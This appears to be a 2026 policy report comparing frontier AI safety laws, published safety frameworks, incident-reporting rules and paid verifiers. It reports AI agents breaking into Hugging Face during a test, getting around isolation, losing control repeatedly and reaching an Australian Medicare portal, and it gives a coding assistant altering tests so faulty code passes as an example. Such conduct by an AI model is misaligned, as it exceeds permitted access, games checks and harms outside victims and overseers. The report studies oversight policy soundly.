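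Internal models could also make the threshold go out of date faster. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model helps to discover a more efficient design and the company then trains a successor below the threshold. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI research accelerates itself without extra chips or staff in 49% of cases, and the pace of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty. The simulations are simplified and don't clearly favour either outcome, but if research did accelerate this way, a review every two years would be far too slow.

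Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would remain a large frontier developer, but its framework and confidential risk summaries have to cover only its frontier models, so the company could leave the more capable successor out of both. Duties that applied to the company as a whole would still cover that model.

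## Whether published safety frameworks change what developers do

These laws require the large developers they cover to publish safety frameworks, and legislators expect publication to improve developers' conduct in two ways. Customers, investors, employees and officials can read a framework and put pressure on a company whose plans look weak. The framework also becomes a promise that an attorney general can enforce. California Assembly staff described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for both safety and accountability.

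The laws require little that leading companies were not already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that legislators passed the modest proposals that mirrored industry practice and dropped the more demanding ones. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and many other companies already did. Any effect must therefore come mainly from raising slower companies' standards to the same level and stopping the leaders from lowering theirs.

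Voluntary promises had a mixed record before the laws. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a plan for managing extreme risks, in September 2023. The company says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, but it is not a neutral judge of its own influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights. That may be because outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot see a company's internal security.

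### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so gaps in scientific knowledge explain only part of the shortfall.

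For enforcement, the wording of the frameworks matters more than the scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry.

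The review also has weaknesses. Its authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit whose staff helped write the standard on which the criteria are based. The scores reward written commitments, so a careful company that wrote little down would score badly. The review came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and it is unverified whether anyone has repeated it on frameworks published under the act. Outsiders have less to review under the EU code because it does not generally require publication.

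### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

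OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the wording in the model's system card. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its internal safety advisory group agreed. But the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on stand-in tests.

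Midas replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Publication made the alleged breach easy to spot, since outsiders needed only public documents and a few days to raise it. Deciding whether a breach occurred would be much harder. A court would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote, and perhaps judge whether a model had an ability that nobody can measure reliably. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they are also reluctant to penalise someone under an unclear rule. If that reluctance prevailed, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks.

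The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As far as published accounts show, no authority had ruled on the complaint by 4 December. Midas founder Tyler Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and later incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims unfair competition and public nuisance. Much of it concerns alleged broken promises. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure and closely monitored environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

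OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

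Whether the state also relies on SB 53 is unverified. The state's unfair-competition claim covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support it. But the older laws suit the case better. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state had concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the act creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. SB 53 also provides only a financial penalty when a developer breaks its framework, whereas the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works.

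The older laws have much smaller penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One maximum penalty under SB 53 equals 400 of those penalties, though a court might count a great many violations.

If California wins on these claims, it will have enforced a company's public safety statements without needing a frontier AI law. SB 53 would still matter because it requires large developers to make such statements, and a company that says nothing about its testing cannot mislead anyone about it.

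The suit also suggests how much companies can leave out of what they publish. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests, though these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

In August, OpenAI called on California to tighten SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI could have bound itself by adding the monitoring to its own framework, but a law would also bind its rivals. Governor Newsom later signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI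 models* reported, but whether either one amends SB 53 is unverified.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Competition also explains the best-known retreat from a published framework. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

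The reasoning is that a company pausing alone could leave the frontier to less careful developers. Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, because the company is then most tempted to continue.

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped the RSP's promise to pause, but the act did not prevent the change. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Whether it also contained the promise to pause is unverified. If it did not, Anthropic could drop the promise without changing the document that the act enforces.

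Anthropic explained this arrangement openly, and the act allows it. But a company that keeps two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one the attorney general cannot directly enforce. The act's ban on misleading statements would cover both documents, so the state could have sued if Anthropic had secretly abandoned the pause while still advertising it.

If the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have had to honour it until the day it changed the text. It would then have had 30 days, until 26 March, to publish the new version and its reasons. The act would not have required advance notice, an official's approval, a replacement of equal strength or a pause after the change, so a company that expected to trigger its own pause clause could delete the clause first.

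The EU code goes further. A signatory agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risk acceptable, and it cannot edit that condition out of its framework. The AI Office can question the signatory's judgement. Under the FRONTIER Act, no large developer could remove a pause clause if the regulations made it part of the minimum. Otherwise, the result would be much the same as in California.

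Legislators have good reason to allow revisions, because companies would make fewer promises if they could never withdraw them, and plans go out of date quickly. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four more times by 8 July, making five versions in 134 days. It lists every version in a changelog, so outsiders can compare them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. The 30-day rule would at least force large developers to give one.

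### Disclosure rules in other fields

Economists have studied older disclosure rules for decades. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report that lists contaminants and any breaches of drinking-water standards. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must send it to every customer, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) used that difference to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that mailed reports cut larger suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

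Households could not switch to another water company, so the effect probably came from complaints, local politics or managers' fear of embarrassment. But the estimate assumes that large and small suppliers would otherwise have followed similar trends.

A drop in violations may also overstate how much the water improved. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling Out*, found evidence that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples to avoid breaking a rule on bacteria. A large supplier broke the rule if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A supplier with three positives in 40 samples (7.5%) could therefore avoid a violation by taking 20 more samples that all tested negative, which would lower its rate to exactly 5%.

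Restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous success, but part of that success has not held up. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades based on their inspection scores, on cards they could display. Some cities made display compulsory sooner than others, and *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this difference to measure the effect of the grades. It found that scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants' revenue became more dependent on their hygiene. It also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

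Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in admissions in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. The rise in scores still holds, but many scores clustered just above the cut-off for an A, which suggests that some inspectors were generous.

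Much of the danger from toxic chemical releases, as from frontier AI, falls on people who do not buy the product. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies with the largest share-price falls later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

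Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, but it is uncertain how much of that drop the inventory caused. Researchers have no comparison group because every factory began reporting at once, and Congress also tightened air-pollution law in 1990. The companies also estimated their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that the reported cuts did not always match readings from the agency's air monitors.

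Part of the decline came from factories that no longer had to report. A factory that uses less than a set amount of a chemical can stop reporting it, even if it still releases some. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A developer could drop out of the record in the same way by keeping its training runs just under 10^26 operations.

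### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) compared eight American policies in *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies*. They concluded that disclosure works when the information fits into decisions that readers and companies already make. That is easier when readers can compare one company with another and have some way to respond:

| | Common measure | Who can respond | Who produces the figures |
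|---|---|---|---|
| Water reports | contaminant levels against legal limits | customers, through complaints and local politics | suppliers, using set methods |
| Restaurant grades | one letter | diners choosing where to eat | public inspectors |
| Toxics inventory | pounds of each chemical | investors and neighbours | the companies |
| Frontier AI frameworks | none | business customers, investors, employees and officials | the developers |

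Frontier AI safety frameworks are clearly not comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they differ in their risk tiers, thresholds, testing frequency, and the margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. One company may promise to delete a dangerous model's weights, while another promises only to pause. A "high" rating from OpenAI therefore cannot be compared with a risk level at Anthropic. CAISI's published assessments could have provided a common measure, but the administration stopped them in June.

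Water customers could also compare each reading with a legal limit. No American law sets a maximum level of danger for a frontier model, so a reader may learn exactly what a company found without knowing whether that level of danger is acceptable.

Readers of safety frameworks have more power to respond than water customers did, though that power is uneven. Business customers can switch between several developers, which water customers could not do. Developers are also few enough that specialists can read every framework and explain it to everyone else, as SaferAI and Midas have tried to do. But customers gain from a more capable model and may bear little of the risk. Hugging Face was attacked by models that OpenAI had not yet released, and in that case there is no obvious equivalent to a boycott by diners or shoppers.

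Officials have been quicker to respond. On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states were reacting to an attack that had already happened, whereas a framework is supposed to let people object beforehand. The Midas complaint tried to do that, but it has produced no known official action.

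Regulations under the FRONTIER Act could make results easier to compare by requiring every large developer to report them from the same tests. Companies would then have a reason to aim for the published number, as some water suppliers did, and a developer could train a model on questions like those in the test. Whoever ran the tests would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

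## What incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

Developers set out their plans in safety frameworks and use incident reports to tell officials that something has gone wrong. Lawmakers disagree on which events are serious enough to report, so a developer could have to report an event within three days under one text but not have to report it under another. On 4 December 2026, only California's SB 53 and the EU rules were in force.

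| Text | Status | Events to report | Usual deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | in force | weight theft or loss of control that injures someone; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | exempt from records requests |
| New York RAISE Act | law from 1 January 2027 | same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | new office in the Department of Financial Services | unverified for incident reports |
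| Illinois SB 315 | law from 1 January 2027 | same | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | exempt from records requests |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | in force; code voluntary | serious harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights; serious cyber breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | officials must protect confidential information |
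| FRONTIER Act | bill | unauthorised access to weights; any loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Commerce Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | access limited to staff who need it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | bill | outside testing only: resisting shutdown; hiding from monitors; loss of control; 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days from awareness | Department of Homeland Security | exempt from records requests |
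| AI Incident Reporting Act | bill | attempts to evade control; weight theft; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce Secretary | exempt from records requests |

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those reports go to the police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority.

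### Whether someone must be hurt first

Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies copied a leading model's weights and stored them for later use, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, even though officials could do most to limit the damage in the first few days. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a broader definition that also covers theft that damages property. That definition helps decide which employees the chapter protects, but it does not extend the duty to report.

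The clause on loss of control applies only if the loss of control causes death or injury. The clause on catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One clause requires no actual harm, although Future of Privacy Forum describes the state definitions as requiring it. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce such behavior.

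The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement for weight theft and loss of control. It does not define "loss of control", so developers might disagree about whether a model that ignores one instruction qualifies. The Kill Switch Act defines the term very broadly. Its definition covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could include a coding assistant that alters a test so that its faulty program passes.

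Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, has also written a reporting bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would require developers to report some discoveries as well as events. For example, a developer that found that a model could materially speed up attacks on critical infrastructure would have to report this even if nobody had carried out such an attack. The Commerce Secretary would first have to decide which developers and models the duty covers.

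The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The cybersecurity category includes the theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks. The act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that it need not report a breach without serious consequences.

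### When the deadline starts

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline, but when the period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Under the RAISE clause reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident.

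Suppose engineers found strong evidence of an incident on 1 March 2027 and the company confirmed it on 12 March. New York could expect a report by 4 March. If "discovery" in California's SB 53 meant confirmation, the report there would be due on 27 March, more than three weeks later. California could argue that discovery came earlier, but the law does not define the term.

Every deadline depends on what the developer knows. If a company records its models' actions but nobody reads the records, months can pass before the reporting period begins. The EU code asks signatories to have methods for finding serious incidents, whereas SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they identify them. In August, OpenAI proposed that California require monitoring during training and evaluation. This would therefore do more than a shorter deadline.

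Reports due quickly can also be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the company was using the model internally. Moran's bill would also require suspected causes and failed safeguards, and follow-up reports as the developer learned more. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used. None of the American texts requires all of this in the first report, and requiring it within 72 hours would probably be impractical.

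### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably done it, and said so publicly the next day. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

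SB 53 was the only American text in force. No injuries were reported, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the deception clause was the only plausible ground for a report. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the clause's exclusion for testing might not have applied. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other, but getting around isolation is not necessarily deception. Pho reported that the state had concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. The New York and Illinois definitions would probably have led to the same result.

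The FRONTIER Act would very likely have required a report. Agents that attack an outside company during an internal test are a clear example of lost control, and the bill's only exclusion for testing applies to deception. If the deadline ran from 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a report would have been due by 4 August if the breach counted. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The bill's sponsors could reply that this test stopped being red-teaming, or adversarial testing, once the agents reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment". But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. Even if officials accepted the sponsors' argument, they would still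 have to show that one of the models met the bill's revenue test.

Moran's bill has a narrower exclusion. It exempts an attempt to evade control from reporting only if an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour was the sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in production. The breach would also have been evidence of a dangerous hacking capability, which is a separate reason to report and has no exclusion for testing. If the bill had covered OpenAI's models, the report would have been due by 27 July.

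Under the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI might argue that the duty did not cover an internal test, particularly for the unreleased model. Whether it filed a report with the AI Office is unverified. The Commission could not fine providers until 2 August.

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before all of these deadlines, so a legal duty to report would not have made the first disclosure faster, though it could have required more detail. METR published its investigation on 26 August, more than five weeks after the statement.

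### The Australian Medicare portal

The second case is a better argument for deadlines. In June 2026, OpenAI's systems gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. The exact day in August is unverified, but OpenAI must have taken between 10 and 40 days to report the access.

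That is longer than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, the five days the EU code sets for a cybersecurity breach, and the seven days in Moran's bill. It would meet a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

Those deadlines might not have applied. SB 53 would have required a report only if someone was hurt, the damage was catastrophic or the model had dangerously deceived OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would have covered the access if it involved a loss of control, and Moran's bill would have covered an attempt by a covered model to get unauthorised access. The Kill Switch Act would have excluded the incident if it happened during structured testing, which is also unverified. In Europe, OpenAI could have questioned whether the duty covered an incident in Australia.

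Even a prompt American report might not have helped Australia. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would go to the Commerce Department, which would have to decide whether to warn a foreign government. SB 53, SB 315 and the three federal bills do not impose a general duty on developers to tell an organisation that their model has broken into its systems. Adding this duty would be simple, and would often help the victim more than a confidential report to a regulator.

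The two cases also suggest a better exclusion for testing. A law could exempt behaviour that stays inside the test environment and require a report as soon as it affects an outside computer. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every result would discourage them from looking for it. That reason for an exemption does not apply once a model affects someone who never agreed to take part.

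### Reports under SB 53 so far

It is unverified whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. As far as published accounts show, California has not accused any company of failing to file one. The state's investigation of OpenAI led to the November lawsuit over unfair competition and public nuisance.

The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. CalMatters (2025) reported that they would instead go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, but SB 53 permits officials to pass them on without requiring it. The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. In August, the State of California's online listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filed summary. If the office reviewed only one or two incidents in 2026, it may struggle to describe them without revealing which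 company was involved.

The other annual reports will start later. The FRONTIER Act would require one by 1 January 2028, and Illinois requires its first by 1 January 2029.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning TWA's.

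The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing reports, and issue alerts about hazards. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports.

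The FAA also generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, though it can still record the violation. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a violation in the previous five years cannot use it.

An AI incident reporting system could copy NASA's neutrality more easily than the anonymity NASA gives pilots who file reports. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a technical description of a model could identify its developer even if the report left out the name. Anonymity would be more useful for individual engineers, who could report a problem without their managers knowing. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public file confidential reports, but the Under Secretary would not have to review them.

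The recipients of incident reports under the AI laws are also less neutral than NASA. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would both receive the reports and be the regulator. Illinois sends reports to the attorney general, who can sue over them. CAISI would be closer to NASA's position if Congress gave it the reports and kept it out of enforcement.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

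A voluntary reporting system cannot show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It used existing powers, so Congress did not have to pass a new law.

The order has fairly objective triggers. A company must report if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash and, for example, someone died or went to hospital, or an airbag inflated. Nobody has to decide whether the automation caused the crash. An AI law could use similar triggers, such as a model connecting to an outside computer without permission, or an unauthorised person copying its weights. This would leave companies less room to argue about what "loss of control" means.

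NHTSA also adjusted the order with experience. In June 2025, it extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Companies report minor crashes involving automated driving systems monthly, and the 2025 revision added a threshold of $1,000 in property damage to reduce paperwork.

The published figures show that raw counts can mislead. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them by Tesla. But Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent it crash data automatically, so it learned of crashes that a rival might have missed. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its models carefully could look worse than one that does not.

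Companies may leave the most damaging facts out of their reports. After a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise did not tell NHTSA in its first reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. NHTSA had video and other evidence to compare with Cruise's account. A regulator checking an AI developer's report would need the model's logs, and the developer may be the only one who has them.

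### Cyber incidents at critical infrastructure

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would require companies in fields such as energy, health care and finance to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. They would have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

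In return, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and courts cannot admit them as evidence. Regulators generally cannot use them to punish the company that filed them. If a company fails to report and CISA has to subpoena the information, the agency can pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

The duty to report depends on detailed rules that CISA must write. Its April 2024 draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations and produced about 210,000 reports over roughly a decade, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion to industry and government. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules and moved its target to May 2026. We have not verified whether it has issued them since.

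For AI, the delay is a reason to put a workable minimum in the statute. The FRONTIER Act does this better than Moran's bill because its definitions and deadline are in the text, and the Under Secretary mainly has to open a reporting channel within 180 days. Under Moran's bill, no developer would owe a report until the Commerce Secretary issued rules on which models were covered.

### Near misses and too many reports

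*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. It treats how far a risk must have developed before a report is due as a separate choice from who reports, who receives the report and whether reporting is compulsory. Congress could therefore require reports of near misses and still set different rules for them than for disasters.

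The case for including near misses is strongest where disasters are rare and severe, because investigators cannot wait for several catastrophes to find a pattern. Moran's bill would cover an incident that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but did not happen for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. An example would be a model that tried to attack a power company but failed because the target computer was offline.

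The clause leaves out near misses that the developer's safeguards stopped. If four of five safeguards failed and the last one held, officials and other developers would want to know about the four failures, even though the company could reasonably say that its safeguards had worked. Other clauses in the bill would cover some of these cases, since an attempt to evade oversight is reportable whether or not it succeeds.

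The main objection is that officials would receive too many trivial reports and miss the serious ones. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. Suppose five developers each had 80 such events a year, and each report took an official two days to review. The 400 reports would take 800 working days, which is the annual work of just under four full-time staff. That is manageable, but the workload could grow quickly as companies run more agents.

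*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and updating it regularly. That would keep the first reports manageable, but the summer's incidents suggest that SB 53's definition is too narrow even as a start. NHTSA's two reporting speeds offer a better compromise. A developer could report within 72 hours if a model affected anyone outside the company, and list events confined to a test in the confidential risk summaries it already has to send every three months. None of the bills divides reports this way.

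### Secrecy and self-incrimination

Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed report could show criminals how to repeat an attack before anyone had fixed the weakness, or reveal trade secrets to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act may protect incident reports too little. It exempts the verifiers' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, but the U.S. House of Representatives text has no similar clause for incident reports. The existing exemption for trade secrets would cover parts of the reports, and officials might have to argue over the rest.

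Too much secrecy would prevent other developers from learning from incidents. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that flaws often affect models from several companies, and proposes standard reports that can go to all of them. According to Crowell & Moring, a bill from Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, would support voluntary reporting and tracking of such flaws. The 2022 cyber law requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter. A quarterly summary would also suit AI better than an annual one because developers replace their models often.

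Companies also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them. In American law, a company has no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate itself, although its employees do. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue over violations of the act. A lawyer who was unsure whether an event qualified might therefore advise the company not to report it. The company would be strongly tempted to follow that advice if it expected lawsuits resulting from a report to cost much more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report.

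Moran's bill would keep reports out of court and stop governments from using them to regulate or punish the developer. Officials could still use the information to prevent a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. Victims could still sue over the incident, but they would need other evidence. That evidence may be hard to get when the developer holds all the logs, unless a court orders it to hand over the original records.

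The ban on using reports for regulation may go too far. If ten reports described the same weakness, the Commerce Department should require a safeguard against it. But the text bars governments from using a report "to regulate" the developer that sent it, and a company could argue that this also blocks rules for the whole industry. Congress could keep the protection against penalties but expressly allow officials to use reports when writing general rules.

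### Cantwell's framework and the November proposals

Senator Cantwell's October framework would require developers to report more kinds of events than the state laws do. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to report agents that slip out of control, models with dangerous hacking abilities, failures of important safeguards, and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face breach would fit at least the first two. The reports would be due "promptly", but Cantwell has not yet published a bill, so it is unclear how many days that means or whether testing would be exempt.

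Representative Trahan's outline of 19 November would also widen the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed mandatory breach reporting as part of a plan for an independent AI safety agency.

Recursive self-improvement will be especially hard to define as an incident, because developers already use models to write code and run experiments. Moran's bill requires developers to report it only when a model shows, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up AI research, and the developer knows or reasonably believes this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety. Under that clause, a developer would not have to report a model that did the same work on an engineer's instructions, however much it sped up the research.

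## Whether verifiers paid by developers can be trusted

When a developer decides whether an incident was serious enough to report, someone else needs to check that decision. From 2028, Illinois will give this kind of checking to private auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. In both cases, the developer chooses and pays the firm that checks it.

How much payment by developers matters depends on the verifier's job. A compliance auditor compares a company's conduct with a written text. If the company's framework commits it to a bioweapons test before every release, the auditor looks for the test records and can usually reach a definite answer. An independent verification organisation (IVO) has to decide whether that test was good enough and whether the safeguards keep the danger acceptable. Competent IVOs could disagree, so a client can press for a favourable judgement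 without asking anyone to lie.

### From regulatory markets to state law

The idea of licensed private verifiers owes most to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would encourage better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of regulators that let standards fall. The scheme depends on the government's willingness to withdraw licences, because companies may otherwise choose lenient regulators.

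Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a version of this in California in 2025 with SB 813. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) reports that certification could have helped protect a developer in lawsuits. Developers would therefore have had good reason to seek certification and just as much reason to look for a lenient certifier.

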